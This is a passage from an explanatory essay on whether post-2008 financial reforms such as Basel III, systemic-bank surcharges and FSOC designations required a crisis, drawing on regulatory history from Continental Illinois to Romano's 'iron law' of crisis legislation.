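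Andrew Crockett thought that risk builds up during booms, when asset prices are high and losses are low, and that recessions reveal it. He therefore wanted banks to build defences in good years and draw on them in bad ones. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) developed the case further and described a shift in this direction as "already under way".

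Spain had adopted a version of the idea in 2000. Banks set aside provisions to cover losses on their loans, and in a boom they tend to set aside little because few borrowers are defaulting. The Bank of Spain tied provisions more closely to average losses over good and bad years. If a bank's loans lost 1 percent a year on average but only 0.2 percent in a boom, under a simple version of the Spanish system it would still set aside 1 percent in the boom and save the difference for a year when losses were higher.

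By October 2006, Malcolm Knight, Crockett's successor, thought these ideas had made more progress than anyone had expected. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (Knight 2006), he reported that several countries in Asia and Europe had tightened mortgage limits, provisioning rules or capital requirements as credit and property prices rose. These cases count against the claim that regulators tighten rules only after a collapse. But Knight also credited the Asian crisis of the late 1990s with teaching supervisors how closely banks and the wider economy affect each other, so the cases are not wholly independent of earlier crises.

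Knight also explained why progress might remain slow. Supervisors could not reliably tell a dangerous boom from a harmless one. Tax authorities and accounting standard-setters had reservations about provisions for losses that had not yet appeared. Voters and markets would resist stricter rules while times were good. He still expected regulation to shift further towards a macroprudential approach, though possibly gradually.

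The Committee's handling of Basel II supports his caution. When it declined to raise the multiplier in May 2006, its chairman was Jaime Caruana, governor of the Bank of Spain, which ran the best-known system for making banks save in good years. Even under him, the Committee accepted lower capital requirements in a boom. It did make Basel II somewhat less sensitive to the economic cycle before finishing it, for instance by asking banks to estimate losses under downturn conditions.

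Work on liquidity was less advanced. The Committee issued principles for managing liquidity risk in September 2008, the month Lehman failed. It must have drafted much of the document before the panic, though probably in response to the strains in credit markets since 2007. The principles described good practice for banks and supervisors but did not include the numerical minimum that Basel III later introduced.

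### From Lehman to Basel III

The Basel Committee says the need to strengthen Basel II fundamentally was apparent "even before Lehman Brothers collapsed". The claim is plausible, but the Committee made it with hindsight, and credit markets had already been in trouble for more than a year when Lehman collapsed in September 2008. The claim is therefore better evidence that some tightening did not require the September panic than that it did not require the crisis at all.

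In July 2009 the Committee amended Basel II to strengthen the treatment of complex securitisations, off-balance-sheet vehicles and banks' trading positions. A year later the Committee agreed on the design of a larger package of capital and liquidity rules. The governors and heads of supervision announced higher capital minimums in September 2010, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the package in November, and the Committee published Basel III in December. Banks had until 2019 to meet most of it in full.

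The package included several older ideas, among them a leverage ratio, which Bair had proposed discussing four years earlier, and a stricter definition of capital. Borio later divided macroprudential policy into a time dimension, which covers how risk builds up over the years, and a cross-sectional dimension, which covers how it is spread across firms. Basel III's countercyclical buffer, which supervisors can raise during a credit boom, addresses the first, and the extra capital for the largest banks addresses the second.

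The Committee had not, however, been preparing to raise the minimum so far. Take a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| Requirement | Before Basel III | Basel III, fully phased in |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Capital conservation buffer, also common equity | None | $2.5 billion |
| Common equity including the buffer | $2 billion | $7 billion |
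| Total capital including the buffer | $8 billion | $10.5 billion |

The 8 percent minimum for total capital had not changed since 1988. The old rules let banks meet most of it with items that protect a bank less well than common equity, such as subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other debts. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a $2 billion loss would wipe out its common equity if it held only the old minimum. If it held $7 billion, it would have $5 billion left. That is above the new $4.5 billion minimum, but the bank would have used part of its buffer, so the rules would limit its dividends until it rebuilt its capital.

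The example shows how much the minimum rose, but not how much more capital banks had to raise. Banks usually hold more than the minimum. At the end of 2023, the American banks in the Federal Reserve's stress test had common equity of 12.7 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Bank Shareholder Payouts May Rise In 2024* (2024). But under the narrower definition of capital, banks could no longer count some of what they had counted before.

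### Direction, size and date

Without the crisis, capital requirements probably would not have gone from falling to rising. In 2006 supervisors expected the minimum for large banks to fall, and the Committee chose not to prevent it. They may never have intended a lasting reduction. The American agencies said they wanted to avoid a material one, and Basel II's formulas would have required more capital as soon as an ordinary recession raised default rates. Supervisors might then have recalibrated the formulas with better data. But this would have kept requirements near their old level, whereas Basel III raised them well above it.

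Regulators were already moving toward other parts of the package before the crisis. American regulators had decided to keep their leverage ratio, the Committee had promised to revisit the definition of capital, and macroprudential ideas were becoming more popular. The crisis gave these proposals much more support.

Basel III more than tripled the common equity requirement, and the size of that increase depended on the crisis more clearly than anything else in the agreement. Bair, one of the strongest advocates of capital before 2008, asked her colleagues to discuss a leverage ratio. None of these speeches and studies proposed an increase close to the one in Basel III. Even after the collapse, the need for consensus kept the requirement lower. American Banker's *Bair: Negotiations Weakened Basel III* reports her saying that the standards were lower than many supervisors wanted, but that international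 agreement was important.

Without the crisis, Basel III would probably not have been agreed as early as 2010. Basel II took almost six years to prepare, and the Committee still had only 13 member countries in 2006. Basel III was published 27 months after Lehman's bankruptcy, even though the Committee had grown to 27 jurisdictions, which should have made consensus slower. In 2006, banks were still building the systems that Basel II required, and supervisors would have had little reason to ask them to start again within four years unless something had gone badly wrong.

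Still, the Committee would probably have kept revising its rules without the crisis. It amended Basel I repeatedly in the 1990s, and it kept changing the standards for years after the crisis, though that later work largely completed reforms begun in response to it. Without a collapse, the Committee might well have tightened the definition of capital and issued the liquidity principles during the following decade. An international leverage ratio would have been less likely, because countries whose banks fell short of it could have blocked it. Minimum liquidity ratios would have been even less likely, because there was not yet an agreed way to set them.

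## Would systemically important firms have been singled out anyway?

Regulators must identify the most dangerous banks before they can require those banks to hold extra capital. American officials had known since at least 1984 that some bank failures would do far more damage than others, but they avoided naming the banks in advance because creditors could read such a list as showing which firms the government would rescue.

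### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois of Chicago was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. It had grown fast in the late 1970s by lending to companies. It also bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that lent speculatively to oil and gas explorers and failed in 1982. Continental had few ordinary depositors. According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, stable "core" deposits had fallen to just under 20 percent of its total by 1981, so it had to keep renewing large short-term deposits, many from abroad. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy frightened the foreign depositors, and within days the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace what they withdrew.

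Deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per depositor, but the FDIC promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and general creditors in full. In July it took on $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and took 80 percent ownership of the company. The top managers lost their jobs and the shareholders lost nearly everything. The R Street Institute, a think tank, therefore describes the episode as more a bailout of the bank's creditors than of the bank.

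Regulators defended the rescue by pointing out that almost 2,300 other banks had money in Continental. The FDIC calculated that 66 of them had more than their entire equity there. Staff of the House Banking Committee replied that these figures overstated the danger because they left out deposit insurance and what creditors would eventually recover from Continental's assets. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, answered that small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and that some would have failed. Later research has not settled the matter. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* describes the evidence from other banks' share prices as mixed but generally weak, though some large institutions had very sizable exposures.

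The rescue is best known for what Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress about it that September. The *Wall Street Journal* reported him as saying that the government "won't currently allow any of the nation's 11 largest banks to fail". His own words were more hesitant: asked by members about the failure of the largest banks, he admitted that "we don't have a way right now" to manage one. Many commentators took him to mean the eleven banks he had just been discussing. His listeners took this gap in the regulators' powers as a guarantee, and Representative Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail".

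### Why nobody published a list

A guarantee of this kind lowers a bank's borrowing costs. Someone with $1 million in a small bank stood to lose part of the $900,000 that was not insured, and would want a higher interest rate for the risk. The same deposit was safe at a bank that the government was sure to save. The Associated Press (1985) reported a House study that concluded this gave the largest banks a competitive advantage in raising money and was unfair to small ones. The guarantee also creates moral hazard, since a bank whose creditors do not worry about its failure can take larger risks without paying more to borrow.

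Gerald Corrigan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a policy of "constructive ambiguity", under which regulators would keep the power to rescue a bank but never let any bank be certain of a rescue. William Seidman, who succeeded Isaac at the FDIC, recalled that regulators agreed to this but that people in the markets knew which banks were too big to fail anyway. If he was right, officials were withholding information that creditors already had. They also gave up the chance to impose stricter rules on those banks, because it is difficult to write special rules for firms without identifying them.

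Congress did not legislate on the problem until 1991, seven years after the rescue, when bank failures had drained the deposit insurance fund. Some members wanted to ban the protection of uninsured depositors, but most regulators wanted to keep some discretion, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act mostly gave them what they wanted. It required the FDIC to handle each failed bank at the least cost to the insurance fund, which often meant losses for large depositors, but it made an exception for systemic risk. The exception could be used only if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommended it and the Treasury Secretary agreed after consulting the president. Other banks would then repay the fund through a special charge.

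The Act did make ordinary rescues rarer. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19 percent of bank failures and assisted rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62 percent from 1992 to 1994. But no very large bank failed in the years just after the Act, so nobody knew what regulators would do with another Continental. The exception was a procedure for handling a bank's failure, and it did not identify any bank beforehand or require any to hold more capital. It also applied only to insured banks, so it could not have been used for Lehman Brothers or AIG.

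The fullest warning before the crisis was *Too Big to Fail: The Hazards of Bank Bailouts* (2004), by Gary Stern, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and his colleague Ron Feldman. They argued that creditors of the largest banks still expected a rescue, despite the 1991 Act, and so let those banks take too much risk. They thought a promise never to rescue any bank would not help, because officials would break it in a panic. Instead, they wanted officials to prepare for a large failure and limit its effects on other firms, so that officials would be willing to let creditors lose money. The book led to no legislation at the time, when banks were highly profitable, but the living wills and liquidation procedure in Dodd-Frank later followed a similar logic.

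### The banks on the list

Dodd-Frank singled out banks by size, using an automatic $50 billion threshold that Congress raised in 2018. Size is a crude measure of danger. EconoFact's *Is Financial Regulation Doing the Right Amount to Prevent Cascading Crises?* (2018) attributes much of the damage from Lehman's failure to its complexity and opacity, and reports Barney Frank's later view that $125 billion might have been a better threshold. One advantage of the low threshold was that it covered too many ordinary regional banks to be easily mistaken for a list of banks the government would save.

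The international list is much more selective. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, first published it in November 2011, along with a package of measures for the firms on it. The Basel Committee devised the scoring method. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), supervisors collect thirteen indicators from a large sample of banks, grouped into five equally weighted categories: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity.

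Each bank's score is its average share of the sample's total across the five categories, in hundredths of a percent. Suppose a bank has 4 percent of the sample's total on size, 2 percent on replaceability and 3 percent on each of the other three. Its average is 3 percent, so it scores 300. A score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and each further 100 points moves it up to a bucket with a higher surcharge. At 300 the bank is in the second bucket and needs extra common equity worth 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or $7.5 billion if those assets are $500 billion. Supervisors can also use their judgement to adjust the result.

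Because the score measures shares, it ranks banks against each other. If every bank in the sample doubled in size and complexity, no score would change, even though the system might have become much more dangerous.

The FSB published its latest list on November 25, 2026. According to *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel 2026), the list has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only BNP Paribas and the Japanese bank MUFG changed buckets.

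| Extra common equity (share of risk-weighted assets) | Number of banks, 2026 | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0 | None |
| 2.5% | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | 5 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 1.5% | 7 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1.0% | 16 | Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Wells Fargo and twelve others |

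Regulators try to keep the top surcharge bucket empty so that the largest banks can see what further growth would cost them, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Banks on the list must also issue debt that regulators can write down or turn into shares if the bank is failing, so that investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. The Federal Reserve sets its own surcharge for American banks.

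The surcharge and the loss-absorbing debt are meant to address the old fear that naming a bank as systemically important would lead creditors to expect a rescue. Some creditors may still expect one, but a named bank must now also hold billions of dollars in additional capital.

### Four companies that were not banks

FSOC has to choose non-banks one at a time. Under Dodd-Frank, it can place a financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. FSOC must consider factors such as the company's borrowing, its links with other large firms and how closely other regulators already watch it. Two-thirds of the ten voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. The company can ask for a hearing first and sue afterwards. The Treasury Secretary's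 vote matters most in practice because it lets any administration stop new designations without changing the law.

FSOC designated AIG, the finance company GE Capital and the insurer Prudential Financial in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, only MetLife challenged its designation in court.

FSOC lifted GE Capital's designation as systemically important in 2016 because its parent, General Electric, had sold most of the business. General Electric had other reasons to leave finance, but shrinking was roughly the response the designation was meant to produce, since it made being large and fragile expensive.

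MetLife argued that it should never have been designated systemically important. According to a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, FSOC argued that distress could force MetLife to sell assets fast enough to disrupt capital markets, that existing regulation would not prevent this, and that the company was so complex that winding it up would prolong the uncertainty. On March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

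In her ruling, she accepted that MetLife was a financial company that FSOC could in principle designate, and she did not find that it was safe, but she called the process "fatally flawed", according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016). FSOC had published guidance on how it would judge companies, then abandoned two of its definitions without saying why. It had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also defined a threat to stability as one that would seriously damage the wider economy, but it did not show that MetLife's failure would cause damage on that scale.

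The judge also faulted FSOC for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. According to the law firm Dechert, she reasoned that FSOC could not know whether designation would do more harm than good without considering the harm. This requirement is sensible for most regulation but hard to meet here. The cost of holding more capital is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen, and there is little data on the failure of giant insurers.

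Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said in a statement, quoted in American Banker, that the ruling left MetLife "subject to even less oversight than before the financial crisis". Lew had grounds for this, because MetLife had owned a bank until 2013 and the Federal Reserve had supervised it as a result. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018. FSOC ended AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018, which left no non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision by designation.

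MetLife's lawsuit is also evidence against the old fear that listing firms would serve mainly as a promise to rescue them. If it had, the label would have made borrowing cheaper, and MetLife should have wanted to keep it. The company evidently thought the label's costs outweighed any such benefit.

FSOC has since rewritten its guidance with each change of administration. In 2019 it adopted an "activities-based" approach. It would look first at risky practices across a whole market and consider designating a single company only if other regulators could not deal with the risk. If several insurers were lending out securities in a dangerous way, for example, FSOC would first ask their regulators to restrict the practice. The 2019 guidance also required a cost-benefit analysis, much as the judge had. In 2023, under President Biden, FSOC dropped both conditions. On March 25, 2026, it voted unanimously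 to propose bringing most of the 2019 version back, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

The new proposal would let FSOC designate a company only if the expected benefits justify the costs, and would add economic growth and economic security to the factors it considers, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would make the path to designation longer and narrower. FSOC was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) summarizes the September 29 meeting and mentions no vote on the proposal.

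There is a reasonable case for regulating activities before singling out firms. Stricter rules for one insurer may just move its risky business to a competitor. The clearing requirement for swaps, which applies to a market rather than a named firm, already deals with much of what went wrong at AIG. But FSOC has few powers to write rules, so the approach depends on other regulators acting on its advice. It would also be slow against a company that is dangerous because of an unusual combination of businesses, as AIG was.

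### What had support before 2008

Small banks had a clear interest in ending the largest banks' advantage, and the 1985 House study shows that they had support in Congress. But they had been asking for equal treatment when a bank failed. Stern and Feldman also wanted creditors to bear losses. Nobody with much influence was campaigning for the largest banks to hold extra capital.

Before the crisis, the largest banks got favorable treatment under Basel II, which regulators expected to lower their required capital. To impose a surcharge instead, supervisors had to reverse their view of whether size made a bank safer or more dangerous. Without the collapse, a public list with a surcharge attached was therefore very unlikely by 2011. It might have come eventually, because a charge that falls only on giant banks costs thousands of small ones nothing, so a politician who proposed it would have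 had allies in every state.

A council like FSOC was much closer to being created before the crisis. The President's Working Group already existed, Paulson's Blueprint had called for someone to watch the whole financial system, and the industry hardly fought the idea in 2009. Congress might well have made the Working Group a permanent council without a crisis, though probably without the power to place companies under Federal Reserve supervision.

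AIG seems to have mattered most for that power over non-banks. Still, the federal government already supervised some such firms before September 2008. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had their own regulator, which most of the House had voted to strengthen. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest independent investment banks as whole groups, although they had volunteered for it. AIG itself had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a savings bank.

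But this oversight depended on what a company owned or had agreed to. No regulator could impose stricter rules on a large insurer or finance company on the grounds that its failure would endanger everyone else. LTCM's near-collapse in 1998 had not persuaded Congress to create such a power. The rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 was a stronger argument for one, since the Federal Reserve had to support a firm it did not supervise. That rescue alone might have led to some authority over investment banks.

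Events in September then removed most of the reason for a power limited to investment banks. Lehman failed, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve without any new law. Both are now on the FSB's list of banks. The obvious remaining gap was companies like AIG, and three of the four companies FSOC later designated were insurers. American states regulate insurance and guard that role closely, and insurers had been content with this. Without the $85 billion loan to AIG, it is hard to see what would have persuaded Congress to let a federal council override that arrangement.

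## Does major financial regulation ever pass without a crisis?

Several legal scholars think most major financial laws are responses to financial crises, as the law that gave FSOC power over insurers was. This is called the crisis-legislation hypothesis. If they are right, a law like Dodd-Frank had little chance of passing in a calm decade. Examples of strict financial laws passed in calm years would suggest that its chances were better.

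Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, reviewed 300 years of evidence on the rules for trading shares and bonds and answered the title's question with "In a nutshell, crashes." The law professor Paul Mahoney reaches a similar view in *Wasting a Crisis*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that hosted a discussion of the book, describes a repeated pattern in which a crisis produces a story about its causes and the story leads to regulation. Mahoney thinks the accepted story about the Great Depression does not match the data, so on his account a crisis can lead to a law even if people are wrong about what caused it.

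The best-known version of the idea that crises drive financial regulation is the "iron law of financial regulation," proposed by Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale. She once described major financial legislation as invariably driven by crises. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, instead claims that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with legislation, but in quiet times may legislate at any point or not at all. Only the older claim makes a crisis necessary for a major law, and so implies that Dodd-Frank needed the 2008 collapse.

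Romano's explanation starts from legislators' wish to be re-elected. A crisis frightens voters, and members of Congress conclude that they must do something beyond what the central bank and the president have already done. In quiet times few voters care about bank regulation, so Congress leaves it to specialists. Romano also thinks that laws passed hastily after a crisis are likely to contain mistakes, but her claim about why they pass doesn't depend on their quality.

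### Do crises cause reform, or is that true by definition?

Economists have argued since the early 1990s over whether economic reform requires a crisis, mostly in countries with high inflation or heavy state control of the economy. Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued in 1993 that a crisis can leave a country better off. Suppose everyone agrees that the government must close its budget deficit, but two groups each want the other to pay the extra tax. While both hold out, the government prints money to cover the deficit. As inflation rises, holding out hurts both groups more, until one gives in. A sharp crisis ends the delay sooner than a mild one.

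The fight over the GSEs was largely about the terms of reform, since the White House and the House of Representatives both wanted a stronger regulator. But before the collapse, the most powerful officials did not want stricter rules for swaps at all.

Dani Rodrik objected in 1996 that the general claim that reform requires a crisis is close to a tautology. People consider reform only when they think existing policy is failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failing policy, so it is unsurprising that reform follows crises. The claim is also hard to refute, because a believer can say that a crisis that led to no reform, such as the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, was not bad enough.

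Drazen and William Easterly avoided this problem in 2001 much as Birkland did for disasters, by choosing a measure of crisis before looking at what happened next. They asked whether countries with terrible economic figures later did better than countries whose figures were merely bad, as they should if only a real crisis forces reform. Countries with extreme inflation did, as did those where the black-market price of foreign currency was far above the official one, but countries with large budget deficits or shrinking economies did not. Only some kinds of economic crisis, then, seem to lead to reform.

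Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody studied finance directly in a 2005 paper on 35 countries between 1973 and 1996. They scored how far each government controlled interest rates, lending and the entry of new banks, among other things, and defined reform as removing these controls. Balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, made reform more likely, while banking crises set it back. Some new governments loosened controls and others tightened them. The finding on banking crises is consistent with Romano's view that they lead to more regulation, but it also shows that whether crises cause reform depends on the type of crisis and the definition of reform.

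### Counting banking laws

Romano tests her iron law on American banking. Economists who date financial crises agree on three in the United States since the Federal Reserve opened: the Great Depression of 1929–33, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91, and the global crisis of 2007–10. In the second, thousands of banks and savings institutions failed, many after reckless property lending. Romano starts with the FDIC's list of the most important laws and removes those that do not deal specifically with banks, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, leaving 25 laws from 1927 to 2010. She counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end.

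Crises drove ten of the 25 laws but not the other fifteen. On this list, the claim that important banking laws need a crisis is false if taken literally, even though the scholar who chose the laws thinks crises matter a great deal.

The weaker claim that crises make laws much more likely could still be true. Testing it requires an estimate of how many laws would follow a crisis by chance. Suppose a country has a crisis every ten years, and a historian counts every law passed in the five years after each one as a response. Those periods cover half of all years, so half of the laws would fall within them on average even if their dates were random. If 12 of 20 laws did, that would be only two more than expected by chance.

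Romano's crisis periods cover 21 of the 84 years from 1927 to 2010, or 25 percent, but contain ten of the laws, or 40 percent. If the laws had been timed at random, about six would be expected in those years, and there would be a roughly 7 percent chance of ten or more. Congress passed at least one important banking law in 48 percent of crisis years and 19 percent of other years, which makes such a law about two and a half times as likely in a crisis year. The difference is statistically significant in Romano's regression.

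The result depends on how one dates the crises.

| Crisis periods | Share of years they cover | Share of laws they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Romano's, up to two years after each crisis | 25% (21 of 84) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| Up to five years after each crisis | 32% (27 of 84) | 52% (13 of 25) |
| Romano's, but with the savings and loan crisis starting in 1980 | 30% (25 of 84) | 48% (12 of 25) |
| Romano's, leaving out 1984–93 and its laws | 15% (11 of 74) | 21% (4 of 19) |

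In every row, crisis periods contain more laws than expected by chance. But much of the pattern comes from the savings and loan crisis, which accounts for six of the ten crisis-driven laws. Without it, four laws fall in crisis periods, compared with about three expected by chance, and these counts are too small to prove much.

About 85 percent of federally insured savings institutions lost money in 1981, three years before the savings and loan crisis begins in Romano's data. Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let these institutions make riskier investments, in the hope that they would earn their way back to health. Romano classes both laws as unconnected with a crisis. Counting them as crisis laws seems at least as reasonable, and it would undermine her claim that crisis laws always increase regulation, because these laws loosened the rules.

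She also reports a "runs test", which checks whether the years with laws are scattered randomly or bunched together. Only the crisis-driven laws are bunched. This result adds little, because she defined crisis-driven laws as those passed in three short periods of the century, so they were almost certain to be bunched.

Romano's evidence on the size of laws is more useful. She counts words that impose duties, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". Crisis-driven laws contain 1,220 of them on average, and other laws 339. Her sample has only ten crisis-driven laws, so one very long law, such as Dodd-Frank (848 pages by Wall's count), can raise the average considerably. The number of such words in federal banking rules grew by an average of 17 percent in the year after a crisis-driven law, against 3 percent after other laws. Romano acknowledges that this difference is no longer statistically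 significant when growth is measured in words added instead of percent. Still, crisis-driven laws are bigger by most of her measures. This better supports the view that Dodd-Frank needed a crisis to be as large as it was than the view that no reform could have passed without one.

### Securities law and banking law

*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) measures a law's importance differently, by how often it is cited. The method adapts citation indexing, the principle behind search engines such as Google, which rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of which laws mattered, though a law can attract citations because it is long or badly drafted.

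Ohlrogge and Conti-Brown find that the crisis-legislation hypothesis fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less, so they advise people who want to reform banking not to wait for a crisis. Romano considers their list of laws unsuitable for testing the iron law and does not use it. But most of the banking laws on her own list also passed outside crises, so the two studies' findings are closer than this disagreement suggests.

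The difference between the two fields may come from who wants new rules when there is no crisis. Investors are scattered and pay little attention until they lose money, so it often takes a crash to unite them. Banking has several organised groups with opposed interests, so one group can push for restrictions on another without waiting for a disaster. Small banks want limits on large ones, and insurers have often wanted to keep banks out of insurance. Dodd-Frank covers both fields, so the hypothesis may hold better for some of its titles than for others.

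Events smaller than a banking crisis also lead to new rules. A paper published by ECGI, a European network of corporate governance scholars, compares corporate scandals with regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funds economics research, published an account of similar work on two centuries of scandals. According to that account, regulators tend to write rules after scandals, but new rules also strongly predict later fraud, partly because firms move their activities to areas the rules do not cover. If scandals come both before and after regulation, a scandal shortly before a law is weak evidence that the scandal caused the law.

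Counting scandals as crises makes the base-rate problem worse. Serious banking crises are rare, but in a country as large as the United States, some financial scandal has occurred within almost any five-year period. Almost every financial law would therefore follow a recent scandal even if scandals had no effect on legislation.

### What else can set off a major law

Congress responded quickly to the banking panic of 1907 with a modest 1908 law that set up a commission to study the monetary system. The Federal Reserve Act, which histories usually present as the answer to the panic, did not pass until 1913. The commission's chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, had proposed a national reserve association run mostly by bankers. In 1912 the Democrats campaigned against his plan and won the presidency with Woodrow Wilson, helped by a Republican split. They then borrowed heavily from Aldrich's work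 when they wrote the act, but put a government board in charge.

The Panic of 1907 put a central bank on the agenda, and the 1912 election decided who would control it. Without the panic, there might have been no commission and no detailed plan to borrow from. But the Federal Reserve Act passed six years after the panic, so it would count as a law without a crisis under Romano's two-year rule. A longer limit would include delayed effects like this one, but also laws unrelated to the last crisis.

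The election of 1988 had a similar effect. Savings institutions had been failing for most of the decade, but neither presidential candidate wanted to discuss it, because politicians in both parties had taken donations from the industry. Two weeks after his inauguration, President George H. W. Bush proposed to close 350 insolvent institutions and reorganise their regulators, and Congress passed most of his plan that summer. The crisis was necessary for a law about failed savings institutions, but it had gone on for years without leading to such a law, so the new administration's decision to act explains the timing better.

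A merger prompted the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Laws from 1933 and 1956 limited how far one company could combine banking, securities and insurance. From 1979, Congress seriously considered removing these limits about every two years, but each time one of the three industries stopped the bill because it feared losing business to the others. In April 1998 the bank Citicorp and the insurance and brokerage group Travelers announced they would merge anyway. Existing law gave the new company, Citigroup, between two and five years to sell the businesses it could not keep, and its chief executives were betting that Congress would change the law before then.

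Citicorp had opposed some of the earlier bills and now lobbied hard for this one. Other large firms eventually told Senate leaders that they wanted a law that year even if it included provisions they disliked. President Clinton signed it in November 1999, 19 months after the merger announcement. The merger made further delay more harmful to people who had been holding out, as a crisis does in Drazen and Grilli's model, but without requiring a bank failure.

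### Six apparent exceptions

People cite several reforms, including Gramm-Leach-Bliley, against the hypothesis that major financial regulation passes only after a crisis. To help answer whether Dodd-Frank and Basel III required a crisis, a counterexample has to have made the rules stricter, and it should not have followed a smaller disaster.

| Reform | Tighter or looser? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
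| US interstate banking law, 1994 | Looser | States had already opened their borders to outside banks |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Mostly looser | The Citicorp–Travelers merger |
| US deposit insurance reform, 2006 | Slightly tighter, with more coverage for savers | An FDIC proposal of 2001; no major scandal |
| US rating agency law, 2006 | Tighter | Enron's collapse in 2001 |
| Australia's reforms after the Wallis inquiry, 1998 | Mainly a reorganisation | A government inquiry; bank losses in the early 1990s |
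| UK single financial regulator, 1997–2001 | Tighter in part | A change of government; bank failures in 1991 and 1995 |

The two American laws of the 1990s mostly removed restrictions. The 1994 law let banking groups buy banks in any state and later run branches across state lines. Wall points out that most states had by then let in out-of-state banks, and that the Federal Reserve had reinterpreted the old rules before the 1999 law to let commercial banks do a good deal of investment banking. The two laws mostly confirmed changes that had already happened, which is much easier than imposing new costs on profitable firms.

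*The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputes that laws like these deregulated finance. It notes that federal spending on banking and financial regulation rose from $190 million in 1960 to $1.9 billion in 2000, and that staff rose from about 2,500 to more than 13,000. These figures show that supervision expanded over four decades, most of them without a banking panic. But an agency can hire more examiners while Congress permits things it used to forbid. Citigroup, for example, could keep its insurance business only because Congress changed the law. Romano's word counts also show that banking rules shrank for a few years in the late 1990s before growing past their old peak.

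The deposit insurance reform is the clearest case of tightening on the list. Under the old rules, the FDIC could not charge premiums to well-run banks while its insurance fund was above a set level, so more than 90 percent of banks paid nothing. Established banks that had paid into the fund in earlier years resented newcomers such as Merrill Lynch, which moved billions of dollars of customers' cash into insured accounts without paying premiums. The FDIC proposed changes in 2001, and in February 2006 President George W. Bush signed a law that let it charge every bank according to risk. The law also raised the insurance limit for retirement accounts to $250,000, which weakened discipline on banks slightly because insured savers have no reason to care how a bank is run. Congress included these changes in a budget bill that the Senate passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

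Congress passed the rating agency law in 2006, a calm year, but the Enron scandal was a major reason for it. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the main ones rated Enron's debt as safe enough for cautious investors until four days before the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The law tightened regulation by requiring agencies to register with the SEC if they wanted official recognition, and by giving the SEC power to inspect them. But it also forbade the SEC to regulate how agencies arrived at their ratings, at a time when they were giving top ratings to subprime mortgage securities.

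Australia's government set up the Wallis inquiry in 1996 to consider how regulation should respond to technology and the growth of financial conglomerates. The inquiry reported in early 1997, before the Asian financial crisis began that July. On its advice, Australia created one agency to supervise the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and another to police how firms treat their customers. This shows that a country can reorganise its regulators in calm times, which the United States had failed to do for sixty years. The reorganisation had much less effect on how strict the rules were. Parliament passed tougher capital rules for insurers in September 2001, six months after the large insurer HIH failed, although the new agency had begun work on them earlier.

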